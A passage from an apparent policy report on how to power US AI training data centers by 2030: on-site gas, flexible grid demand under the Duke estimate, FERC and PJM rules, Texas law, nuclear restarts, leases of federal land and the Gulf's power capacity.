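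Cleaning the exhaust does little to reduce carbon dioxide. At 40% efficiency, a 1 GW site running all year would emit about 4 million tonnes. Thirty such sites would emit about 120 million tonnes, or between 2% and 3% of current US emissions from energy. Developers often promise wind, solar or nuclear power later, but Thomas found that they almost always build gas first. These emissions are a serious drawback of on-site gas. They are a reason to build in the Gulf only if the campus there would run on cleaner power, because burning the same gas in Abu Dhabi would warm the climate just as much.

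Lack of a pipeline can also delay a project. New Mexico blocked a planned gas line to Jupiter in 2026, and the site's fuel cells need gas just as the turbines would have. Developers reduce this risk by building near gas fields. Five states account for 83% of planned on-site capacity, with Texas far ahead, and Ohio and Pennsylvania are close to some of the country's most productive wells.

Generating 30 GW on site would take about 6 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 6% of US production. Producers could probably add that much over several years. If developers built all 189 GW on Martos's list and ran it constantly, they would need about 38 billion cubic feet a day, which would strain supply and raise gas prices for everyone. AI companies could afford the increase. If gas doubled in price, a 1 GW site would pay another $260 million a year, which is small next to its revenue. Households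 and factories would feel the increase much more, and they might press governments to limit new power plants.

Leaving the grid doesn't avoid equipment shortages either. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that weak supply chains for critical electrical equipment can hold back grid supply, on-site plants and bridge power. An off-grid site doesn't need the high-voltage transformers and breakers that would connect it to the grid, but it still needs smaller transformers, switchgear and cable. The turbine shortage is worldwide, and GE Vernova's recent orders include some from Qatar. A developer who moved to the Gulf for its gas could therefore have to wait for turbines from the same factories.

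## Flexible demand and faster grid connection

The US grid could power many more data centers without new power plants if the data centers used less electricity for a few dozen hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimates that the grid could supply about 76 GW of new demand this way. If that estimate is even roughly right, developers facing slow grid connections have another option besides burning gas on site.

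### Why the grid has room most of the time

Utilities build enough plants and lines for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning they expect, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues compared average demand with peak demand in 22 regions that together serve 95% of the country's peak. Across the regions, average demand was 53% of peak demand, and no region was above 61%.

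A data center that always runs at full power adds to peak demand, so the region needs more power plants to serve it. If the data center cuts its use at the peak, the existing plants may be enough. Promising to do this can also shorten the wait for a grid connection, because the slowest and most expensive upgrades are usually the ones that let power lines carry enough electricity when the grid is most strained.

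### The Duke estimate

Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 and treated each region's highest summer and winter peaks as the most its grid could serve. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off:

cut in each hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal peak (or zero, if that is negative)

Suppose a region's peak demand is 100 GW and developers add 10 GW of data centers. When existing demand is below 90 GW, the data centers run at full power. At 93 GW they have to cut 3 GW, and at 100 GW they shut down completely. Norris and colleagues adjusted the size of the new load until the energy cut in an average year reached a chosen share of what the data centers would use if they never cut back.

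| | 0.25% of energy cut | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 13.3 GW | 17.8 GW | 23.6 GW |
| MISO (much of the Midwest and parts of the South) | 11.6 GW | 14.8 GW | 18.5 GW |
| SPP (Great Plains) | 7.7 GW | 9.7 GW | 12.0 GW |
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 6.5 GW | 10.0 GW | 14.7 GW |
| Southern Company (mainly Georgia and Alabama) | 6.4 GW | 7.7 GW | 9.3 GW |
| All 22 regions | 76 GW | 98 GW | 126 GW |
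| Hours a year with some cut | 85 | 177 | 366 |
| Average length of a cut | 1.7 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.5 hours |

A 0.25% cut is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, but the data centers would have to reduce their use in about 85 hours, by roughly a quarter on average. They could keep at least half of their load running in 73 of those hours.

Five large training runs would need 30 GW, about 40% of the 76 GW. On these figures, Texas alone would have just enough room for one such run.

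### What the estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues did not model transmission lines. A region can have plenty of power while the line to a particular site is overloaded, so the 76 GW figure does not show which sites could connect. They also ignored limits on how fast power plants can start up and change their output. They describe the result as a first-order estimate and say the country will still need new plants.

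The Duke method also measures only demand. On PJM's riskiest winter mornings, the problem is partly that too few plants are working. Demand may be well below its record at such times, so the method would show spare capacity that doesn't exist. A cold snap can also last for days, which would be much harder for a data center to handle than cuts averaging 1.7 hours.

The Duke study's treatment of spring and fall is another weakness. Norris and colleagues applied the summer limit to April, May, September and October, and the winter limit to March and November, even though owners shut down plants and lines for maintenance in those months. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) reports that Christopher Pilong, PJM's head of operations planning, told federal regulators in October that data centers' nearly constant demand makes it harder to keep the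 grid reliable in those seasons. Pilong wasn't responding to the Duke study, but his point implies that data centers would have to cut back more often than the study suggests.

Norris and colleagues left out the plants that grid operators hold in reserve, however, which would make their estimate too low. Operators keep this reserve so that they can meet more than the highest demand they have seen. It no longer helps much in PJM, which already has less reserve than it wants.

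The grid's spare capacity is also shrinking, because a new data center that never cuts back draws power year-round, including in hours when a flexible one could have used that capacity. PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, according to FERC. The spare capacity in Duke's figures for PJM would cover 44% of that growth at the lowest level of cuts and 79% at the 1% level, but only if nearly all of the new data centers were flexible.

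The real national figure is therefore probably below 76 GW with 85 hours of cuts a year. Half of 76 GW would still exceed the 30 GW that five large training runs need, though other data centers would be competing for the same capacity.

### What an interruption costs

A developer can pause a training run at a saved point and resume an hour later, or slow all the chips together by lowering their voltage or clock speed. The main drawback is lost computing time.

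Cleanview estimates that an AI data center earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, losing 0.25% of the year's computing would cost $25–30 million. If the developer could only shut down completely rather than reduce its power use, and did so for all 85 hours, it would lose about 1% of the year's computing, or $100–120 million. Those hours amount to about 50 interruptions of 1.7 hours each, so wasting another half hour on every restart would add about $30 million. By comparison, opening a year earlier is worth the full $10–12 billion.

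A training run would not be delayed much either. Even if all 85 hours fell within one 100-day run, it would finish three and a half days late, plus about a day for restarts. Runs split among several sites may have more trouble, because if one site stops, the others have to wait or continue without it. With ten sites in different regions, interruptions could come much more often. A developer would need software that lets sites drop out and rejoin.

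Most developers also run a mix of workloads. A company that splits its computing evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could handle 73 of the 85 hours by pausing only research and training. It would have to interfere with users' requests in only about 12 hours a year.

The data center can also reduce its demand on the grid by switching to another source of power while its chips keep running. Batteries that could run the whole site for two hours could cover a 25% cut for eight hours. Gas generators that a developer installed as bridge power could also cover cuts once the site is connected to the grid. Diesel backup generators are less suitable because air permits limit their use.

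### What trials have shown

In 2012, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that ordinary data centers could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has since reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast. Bitcoin miners have made much deeper cuts. One company in Texas at times cut its power use by 95%, and in one month it earned more from helping the grid than from mining. But a miner loses only the income from the hours it is off, since it has no long calculation to protect, such as an AI training run.

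There is less evidence for AI chips. In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI tested its software on 256 Nvidia chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix and cut their power use by 25% for three hours while keeping the jobs within agreed performance limits. The cut was about as deep as the average cut in the Duke estimate and lasted longer than the average event. The trial makes flexible AI data centers more plausible, but it didn't test frontier training. The 256 chips use less than 1 MW, and the software could choose which of several jobs to slow down, which it couldn't do with a single run on two million chips.

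Few data centers have taken part in programs that pay customers to use less electricity. Norris and colleagues explain that operators' contracts often penalize them for interruptions, while the payments are small. A faster grid connection would be a much bigger reward, so operators' past reluctance may not predict how they would respond if the rules offered one in exchange for flexibility.

### Federal rules

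In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider new rules. According to FERC, one proposal was to speed up grid connection studies, possibly to within 60 days, for customers who agree to cut their power use when needed. In its June 2026 orders, FERC addressed each regional operator separately instead of adopting a single national rule. The law firm Willkie writes in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that this approach has worked well before and limits the risk of lawsuits.

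FERC wants operators to offer a service for "flexible" customers, who are willing and able to limit what they take from the grid under certain conditions. The orders bind only six operators. According to RMI, an energy research organization, FERC only encouraged utilities elsewhere to follow, which leaves out most of the Southeast and much of the West. The utilities left out include Southern Company, which alone has room for 6.4 GW in the Duke estimate.

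Few operators had such a service when FERC acted. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* identifies SPP's conditional service and the options PJM is developing as models for the other operators, which have since made progress. The operators' July reports, summarized by Climate Solutions Law (2026), included plans for a service for customers who respond to prices and a new MISO process for studying large customers in parallel.

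Howland reports that several of the operators' November proposals focused on flexible demand. Comments are due in mid-December, so FERC will probably not decide before 2027. Developers who sign up under the new rules in 2027 could still build and open a data center before 2030, but a long dispute at FERC would use up most of the slack in that schedule.

### PJM's failed plan

In August 2026, PJM tried to speed up connections by proposing that new data centers could connect without bringing new power plants if they agreed to be the first to cut back or switch to backup power when supplies ran dangerously low. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM would have told utilities to reduce these customers' demand before taking any step that would black out households.

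The plan would also have reduced PJM's need for new plants. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, that PJM would have stopped buying capacity for customers in this group starting with the 2029/30 auction. Each gigawatt of data center demand at the peak normally adds 0.94 GW to the accredited capacity PJM must secure, but a gigawatt that PJM could switch off would have added none.

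FERC rejected this part of the plan in October because most data centers are retail customers, and states decide the terms on which retail customers get power. It kept only a registry of large customers and the 50 MW threshold that defines them. The ruling was about who may order the cuts, so it leaves room for a voluntary version in which a data center agrees to be flexible in its contract with the local utility, and the utility buys a matching service from PJM. FERC asked for something close to this in its June order.

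Flexible connection is further along for data centers that share a power plant's connection to the grid. FERC (2026) has directed PJM to offer them an interim service that lets them draw power before the necessary grid upgrades are finished, provided PJM can interrupt it. They can also choose a permanent service that limits how much power they take from the grid. The interim service is close to ideal for a training site, which could start work years earlier and accept interruptions only until the upgrades are done.

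PJM has also taken steps to add supply. It now has a fast track for up to ten large power plant projects a year. Troutman Energy Report says FERC accepted the fast track in time for it to start on July 31, 2026. PJM also planned a special auction for new power plants, but FERC suspended that until February 28, 2027 to settle who should pay.

In *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, Howland (2026) reports that PJM might buy as little as 630 MW in its backstop auction, instead of the planned 6,800 MW, because utilities have lowered their demand forecasts for large customers. That drop is nearly as big as the shortfall in PJM's July auction. Part of the shortfall may have come from data centers that nobody was going to build, though the drop doesn't prove that the shortfall has gone.

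### Texas

Texas was able to impose by state law what PJM could not get through FERC, because ERCOT is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must let ERCOT cut their supply in an emergency, and ERCOT can tell sites with backup generators to use them. The law also requires developers to pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose whether they have requested a similar connection elsewhere in the state, which should remove some duplicate requests from ERCOT's queue.

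ERCOT has also been moving from studying large customers one at a time to studying them in batches. When it studies them separately, each new agreement can change the results for nearby customers, and engineers then have to redo those studies. Batching avoids much of that repetition, although one late or oversized project can affect the whole group.

Flexible customers can also get more power in Texas. Since 2022, ERCOT has been willing to study customers whose power use it can control as flexible, which may let more of them connect in the same place. Bitcoin miners had registered more than 750 MW on those terms by the time of the Duke study. Newer rules cover campuses that bring their own generators and draw little from the grid, so a developer in Texas now has several ways to start before all the power lines are ready.

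### How much reform could add

The broadest estimate of what changes like these could achieve is RAND's total of 92 to 297 GW by 2030. RAND started with 66 barriers to adding power and kept 17 that the federal government could help remove in time.

Faster and better use of grid connections accounts for 65 to 130 GW of that, the largest share at the low end. Many existing plants don't use their full connection all the time, so a developer could add batteries or another plant at the same site without going through the whole queue. A new plant can also take over the connection of one that is closing. PJM has had a separate process for such replacements since FERC approved it in January 2026 (*Order Accepting Tariff Revisions*, 2026). How much these connections help at peak demand depends on what developers build, since solar contributes little then.

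RAND expects faster permitting, including better use of federal land, to add 16 to 54 GW. It expects the least from grid-enhancing technology, at 0 to just over 7 GW. This technology includes sensors that show when a line can safely carry more power, such as in cool weather, and equipment that steers power away from crowded lines. Despite their small total, these tools can be valuable if they free up the one line that a large campus is waiting for.

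The estimate for supplemental generation, which includes flexible data centers, backup generators, and on-site power plants, runs from 11 to 106 GW. The range is wide because the result depends on how many data centers take part and whether regulators let them run their generators more often. Norris and colleagues counted much of the same capacity in a different way, so adding their 76 GW to RAND's total would count that capacity twice.

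RAND calculates its totals by adding its four ranges, which can count the same capacity twice when one reform depends on another. Suppose 20 GW of new plants lack both a permit and a grid connection. Speeding up only permits or only connections would bring none of them into service. Doing both would add 20 GW, but crediting each reform with the full 20 GW would give a total of 40. RAND therefore recommends pursuing the reforms together, and a government that managed only one or two of them should expect less capacity than RAND lists for those reforms.

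A developer planning a training run does not have to wait for all of this. It needs only a few sites where the local utility will accept a flexible customer, and it can offer more flexibility than a hospital, a factory or even a chatbot service. Texas already offers such terms, and PJM has been ordered to offer them to data centers beside power plants. The remaining obstacle is often physical, because agreeing to switch off for 85 hours a year does not get a transformer delivered sooner.

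## Nuclear power and federal land

The US government is also promoting nuclear energy and data centers on federal land as ways to power AI at home. Officials often combine the two, as in a plan to run a South Carolina data center on gas until reactors can take over. Federal land mainly adds places to build rather than power. Nuclear power will probably add about 3 GW by the end of 2030, half of what one 6 GW training run needs. Federal sites could eventually host much more than that, but the first projects will burn gas and are already behind schedule.

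### Contracts with running reactors

An AI company can get nuclear power fastest by buying it from a plant that is already running. In 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta agreed to buy the 1,121 MW output of the Clinton plant in Illinois from 2027. Apart from a 30 MW upgrade at Clinton, these contracts add no generating capacity, so the customers who previously used that electricity will have to get power elsewhere.

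In 2024, the Institute for Progress counted existing reactors among the near-term options for powering data centers. They are a good option for a single developer because a site beside a large plant may not need a long new transmission line. But a 1 GW data center that buys from an existing reactor adds as much to the region's peak demand as one that buys from the grid. The country ends up with more power only if the reactor would otherwise have closed. That may be true of the Clinton plant, since Meta's contract there starts when a state subsidy ends.

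### Reopening three closed reactors

Three US companies are trying to reopen reactors that closed between 2019 and 2022. The reactors closed mostly because their power was too expensive. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) gives their combined output as 2.25 GW and notes that no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after decommissioning began.

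| Plant | Size | Closed | First restart target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | 2025 | Fuel loaded, tests remaining |
| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island 1) | 835 MW | 2019 | 2028 | Now due in 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Early 2029 | Still due in early 2029 |

Palisades is the closest to restarting and has had the most trouble. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. By November 30 all 204 assemblies were in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, bring the reactor up to normal temperature and pressure, start the nuclear reaction, connect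 the generator to the grid and raise its output in stages.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected the Palisades plant to be running by the end of 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power plant will restart before end of year*). He had also suggested that late November was possible, but Holtec gave no date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast*). Late November has passed, and with so many steps left, the end of the year looks optimistic too. A few more months would make little difference to the supply in 2030.

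Crane's owner, Constellation, has a 20-year contract to sell the plant's power to Microsoft. Crane is ahead of its original schedule. In July, federal regulators said it was on track to generate power by mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has since finished its environmental review, but in September Constellation was still waiting for it to approve an exemption and three license changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

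Even a reactor that ran for decades can have trouble reconnecting to the grid. Constellation needed FERC's approval to transfer 760 MW of connection rights to the Crane reactor from a power plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). If the Philadelphia plant would otherwise have kept running, the region gains less than Crane's full 835 MW.

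The Duane Arnold nuclear plant has a 25-year contract with Google and received a certificate from Iowa's utility regulator in June, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Its owner, NextEra, still needs federal approval. The restart could be delayed by more than a year and still happen before the end of 2030.

The Energy Department is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three restarts, or about $1,950 per kilowatt. That is roughly the full price of a new combined-cycle gas plant, and the owners are also spending their own money. Restarts are therefore not especially cheap, but the plants can run for decades without burning gas.

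Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the owners aren't spending enough on safety. He told the Associated Press that most US reactors date from between 1970 and 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, but that climate change is making extreme weather worse. Duane Arnold, for example, closed a few weeks early in 2020 after a violent windstorm damaged it. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, replied that a restart is a lot of work but relatively straightforward. The owner has to rehire and retrain staff, check the equipment, secure fuel and get the license restored.

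Events at Palisades partly support both of them. Holtec fixed the fuel problem within weeks, but work went on despite findings about safety in the plant's work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*). A serious accident or failed inspection at one restarted plant could also delay the other two.

### Upgrades and new reactors

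Owners can get more power from a running reactor by improving its fuel, pumps or turbines, or by measuring its heat output more precisely so that it can safely run closer to its limit. The NRC approved about 8 GW of such upgrades between 1977 and the early 2020s, or less than 0.2 GW a year. In May 2025, President Trump set a goal of 5 GW of upgrades by 2030, and the Energy Department is now lending billions of dollars for them. At the historical pace, upgrades would add about 0.7 GW in the next four years. The loans should speed up the work, but owners usually make the biggest changes while a reactor is shut down for refueling, which happens only every 18 to 24 months.

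New large reactors will add no electricity by 2030. The last two to open in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Trump's goal is to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030, so even meeting it would add no electricity by then.

Small reactors are supposed to be quicker to build because factories can make more of the parts, but the first ones will supply very little power. Kairos Power's Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is due to start operating in 2030 and deliver up to 50 MW, according to eWeek. At 3 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 17,000 chips, while a 6 GW training run would use 2 million.

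A larger advanced reactor, TerraPower's 345 MW plant in Wyoming, was originally due in 2028, then delayed to 2030. In September 2026, a World Nuclear News headline reported that the construction company Bechtel was stepping away from the project. Losing a major contractor makes the 2030 date hard to rely on.

In 2024, the Institute for Progress hoped that small reactors could supplement on-site gas "within a few years" and eventually replace it. That now looks too optimistic for any large AI site this decade. Anthropic was more cautious in 2025, suggesting that solar, batteries and geothermal power might be cheaper until advanced reactors are ready.

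### How much nuclear power could run by the end of 2030

| Type of project | Likely addition | If every plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with running reactors | 0 | 0 |
| Restarts | 2.25 GW | 2.25 GW |
| Upgrades | 0.7 GW | 5 GW |
| New large reactors | 0 | 0 |
| Small and advanced reactors | 0 | 0.4 GW |
| Total | About 3 GW | About 7.7 GW |

The likely total of 3 GW is a tenth of the 30 GW that five simultaneous 6 GW training runs would need, and about 3% of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky expects all US AI data centers to need in 2030. SemiAnalysis forecasts 21 GW of new US data centers in 2026, so 3 GW would cover less than two months of that growth. If every plan in the table succeeded, nuclear power could supply one large training run, provided no other customer wanted the electricity.

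Those percentages understate nuclear power's value to the grid. Under its latest ratings, PJM counts 3 GW of reactors as about 2.9 GW of capacity during the hours when a power shortage is most likely. It would take about 41 GW of solar panels to provide the same accredited capacity. Most of the benefit will go to Pennsylvania and the Midwest, where the three restarts are.

### What federal land removes and what it leaves

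A developer who builds on federal land doesn't need state or local land-use permits. Anthropic considers this the main benefit, because slow zoning decisions are among the most common reasons energy projects fail. Building there also avoids some other state restrictions, and a transmission line that crosses only federal land needs no state or local approval.

In exchange, the developer needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as leasing land for a data center. These reviews can take years. Anthropic still thinks the exchange is worthwhile because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power to speed up a county zoning board's decisions.

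Gas plants on federal land still need air permits, and developers still have to comply with protections for endangered species, wetlands and historic sites. They also need a grid connection, or enough generators to do without one. The land may already have a substation, but developers still have to order turbines, and orders for federal sites get no priority over orders for private ones.

States may also keep control over electricity sales. Kentucky's Public Service Commission, for example, must approve the power contract for the data center at the Energy Department's Paducah site.

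### From the first order to the first leases

In January 2025, President Biden signed an order opening Energy Department and Defense Department land to data centers, according to Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025). The Trump administration kept the idea. In April it published a list of 16 possible sites and aimed to have data centers operating by the end of 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*.

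On July 23, 2025, Trump replaced Biden's order with a new one. It removed the clean-energy rules and simplified environmental reviews, according to RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*. Trump also told agencies with a lot of land to look for sites. The next day, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina (Marshall, 2025, *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*). It later added Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio.

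| Site | Plan | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | About 10 GW of data centers, mostly gas-powered | Partnership announced in March 2026, lease not complete in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW data center, 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen in July 2026, lease not complete in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW data center, about 2 GW of gas and later nuclear | One company chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
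| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two parcels, 95 and 150 acres | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | No size announced | Proposals requested in September 2025 |

Paducah has the most detailed plan. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop the data center, and NextEra is to build the power plants and batteries and upgrade existing transmission lines. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the Department of Energy promises that the project will have more generation and storage than the campus needs, leaving some for the regional grid. Under PJM's ratings, the gas plants would count as only 1.5 GW in the riskiest hours, less than the campus's 1.8 GW. Keeping the promise in those hours therefore depends on the batteries, which a long cold spell could drain.

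Amentum, the company chosen at Savannah River, is negotiating but does not have a final lease, and the project still needs permits and other federal approvals, according to NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency that runs nuclear weapons sites. The plan is to use gas power first, "bridging to nuclear energy". Given the pace of small-reactor development, the gas plants will probably run well into the 2030s.

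The Energy Department asked companies for proposals to build data centers at Oak Ridge and then declined them. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds) cites a spokesman as saying the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. The department hasn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

The program is well behind its original schedule. According to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*, the department expected it might choose developers by the end of 2025, but it announced the choices for Paducah and Savannah River in July 2026. It now expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, four years after its original target for sites to start operating. The delay to first operation may be shorter, because a campus can open in stages and part of Paducah could be running in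 2029 or 2030.

Portsmouth could matter most for training because it is the only one of the five sites big enough for a 6 GW run. But its developer, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, plans 9.2 GW of gas plants there, almost half the capacity of the gas turbines GE Vernova makes in a year. Getting all of them running by 2030 would be very difficult. A few gigawatts across all five sites by then would be a good result. Most of that power would come from gas plants that researchers may already include in their national totals, so adding it could count it twice.

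### RAND's ranking of 22 sites

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 Energy Department sites with two private data centers and three retired power plants. The researchers scored each site in five areas:

- energy supply
- the energy system, including the grid
- supporting infrastructure
- environmental factors
- governance and the local community

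Most sites showed only moderate potential. The three highest-ranked were the Stargate site and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Stargate is private, so a good site doesn't have to be federally owned. The other two are federal, but the Energy Department did not include either in its first four sites.

There may be good reasons for that. Pantex and Kansas City both do nuclear weapons work, and the government may not want a private campus next to that work. Pantex has about 380 acres on offer, less than half the size of the Abilene campus, plus 5,700 acres that the government leases from Texas Tech University, according to RCR Wireless' *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?*. A combined score is also a limited guide to how soon a site could be ready, because a site with plenty of gas, water and local support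 could rank well and still wait four years for a transformer.

The RAND paper *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the most practical way to add power before 2030 is to use existing power plants and grid equipment, because permits, regulation and supply chains hold back new construction. It rated the Rockport power plant in Indiana, which is not on federal land, as the most feasible single site. It estimated that the plant could provide 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030, nearly twice the output of the three restarted reactors. It rated Portsmouth as having medium potential, which federal investment could raise to high.

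A developer's best reason to choose a former uranium enrichment plant may be the transmission equipment already there. Enriching uranium took enormous amounts of electricity, and the Energy Department advertises the Paducah site's transmission capacity along with its water, fiber and land. A retired coal plant can offer similar advantages.

### What Anthropic proposed and what the government adopted

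Anthropic published its plan for federal land two days before Trump's July 2025 order. The two overlap, but the plan probably came too late to have much influence on the order.

Anthropic wanted the government to lease Energy and Defense Department land in the West for data centers, near land the Bureau of Land Management could lease for power plants. The bureau had already studied the effects of solar projects on more than 30 million acres there, so later reviews could be shorter. The Energy Department adopted the idea of leasing, but four of its five sites are in the East, and the three with announced plans rely mainly on gas.

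Anthropic's second proposal was a programmatic review, in which agencies study the general effects of AI data centers before choosing any site and could then reuse that work for each project. Anthropic also recommended categorical exclusions, which exempt types of projects that normally do little environmental harm from a detailed NEPA review. Trump's order directed agencies to identify existing exclusions and create new ones. It also called for a programmatic approach to endangered species, but not the general NEPA review of data centers that Anthropic had suggested.

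Transmission was the third part of the plan. New lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, partly because states must approve them. Anthropic argued that the Energy Department could avoid the need for state approval by becoming a partner in a line. States can regulate a federal agency only if Congress lets them, and Anthropic read Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 as not giving them that power. Section 1222 applies only in the parts of the West and Southwest served by two federal power agencies, but Anthropic pointed to a 2021 law that grants similar powers elsewhere. Anthropic had in mind lines of several dozen miles within one state.

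Anthropic suggested that the department invite companies to propose such lines. In late 2025 the department asked for information on grid projects and areas that needed investment, and Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues responded. The request was useful, but it was a much smaller step than approving a line over a state's objections. Using these powers could also lead to a long court fight with the state, which would make the line too late for a data center that had to open by 2030.

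Leases at the two leading sites were still incomplete in August 2026, so the program will almost certainly miss Anthropic's 2026 deadline for permits and therefore won't open anything large in 2028. A site with permits by the end of 2028 could still open in 2030 if its power plants were ready.

### Environmental review and local consent

A faster environmental review can miss problems specific to one site. Paducah and Portsmouth are both still being decontaminated after decades of enriching uranium, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026), an Associated Press report. A general study of data centers would not cover what is in the soil at Paducah or how noise from its gas plants would affect the nearest houses.

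Anthropic says agencies can use the general study for what all sites have in common and avoid the hardest problems by choosing sites carefully. That works well for effects such as water use, but contaminated land still needs its own study. Skipping that study could lose more time than it saves if a court later stops construction. However, reusing a contaminated industrial site may do less harm than clearing farmland or forest for the same campus.

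The lack of local consent is a more basic objection, since avoiding local zoning is one of the main attractions of federal land. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes the program as partly an effort to "overcome growing local opposition". The two counties around Oak Ridge have each adopted a two-year ban on new data centers, although the bans don't apply within the city. The Energy Department said only that it turned away from Oak Ridge to focus on other sites, so it is unclear whether local opposition played a part.

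The department promised to consult states, local governments and tribes, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. Unlike a zoning vote, consultation doesn't let residents refuse a project. But at Paducah, the local electric cooperative and the city's power company are partners in the project, and a Kentucky congressman reported strong support from local and state officials. Places that lost jobs when a federal plant closed may welcome a data center more than a suburb would.

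The government also has practical reasons to seek local support. If a project needs a state air permit, a state-approved power contract and a connection to a local utility, opponents have several chances to delay it, even when the county has no vote on the land.

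## How much power the Gulf can supply, and when

The fourth premise of the necessity claim is that the Gulf can supply the power for frontier training, and sooner than the United States can. By December 8, 2026, nearly 19 months after the United States and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the developer had finished two buildings and begun testing them. The UAE can probably power the first gigawatt of the campus by late 2028 or early 2029. It is unlikely to have all 5 GW running by 2030, because that would take more power plants, more gas and far more American chips, and the Iran war has made the government reconsider where to build.

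### Oil wealth and electricity

The six Gulf states hold about 21% of the world's natural gas reserves and 33% of its crude oil, according to the Middle East Institute, which sees energy as their decisive advantage in AI. But before a data center can run on that gas, someone has to produce and process it, build a power plant to burn it and run a power line to the site.

Kuwait has a lot of oil but still struggles to supply its own customers with electricity. The National's *How UAE's Adnoc is building a gas strategy* (2026) attributes this to years of underinvestment, a lack of gas, and Iranian attacks on power and water plants. The UAE is in a much better position and plans to send Kuwait electricity, but it normally imports about 1.7 billion cubic feet of gas a day from Qatar.

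The Gulf states have advantages in building power plants. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a Rice University working paper, identifies the main ones as cheap fuel, available land and state-owned companies that control most generation and distribution. Local opposition, which has stopped many American projects, is rare. Solar power is also extremely cheap. In October 2025, Saudi Arabia awarded a contract for a 1.4 GW solar plant at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest price ever for solar.

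### Summer peaks and spare capacity in winter

The UAE had 43.5 GW of installed capacity in 2023, according to Petroleum Economist's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*. It used 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 19.7 GW, according to *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. So on average more than half of the country's capacity is idle, although that includes solar farms at night and plants under repair.

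The emirate of Abu Dhabi, where the campus is, generates about 100 TWh a year from roughly 25 GW of capacity, according to *AI, analytics power Abu Dhabi's strategy for more efficient energy use* (Ibrahim, 2026). That is an average of 11.4 GW. The energy newsletter MEES reported peak demand of 16.4 GW in 2022 and an official forecast of 21.6 GW for 2029.

Air conditioning drives peak demand, so demand in winter is well below average. Abu Dhabi therefore probably has more than 10 GW of spare rated capacity on a typical winter day. It could run a 5 GW campus in January with the plants it already has. But a training campus runs all year, and in August most of that spare capacity is in use.

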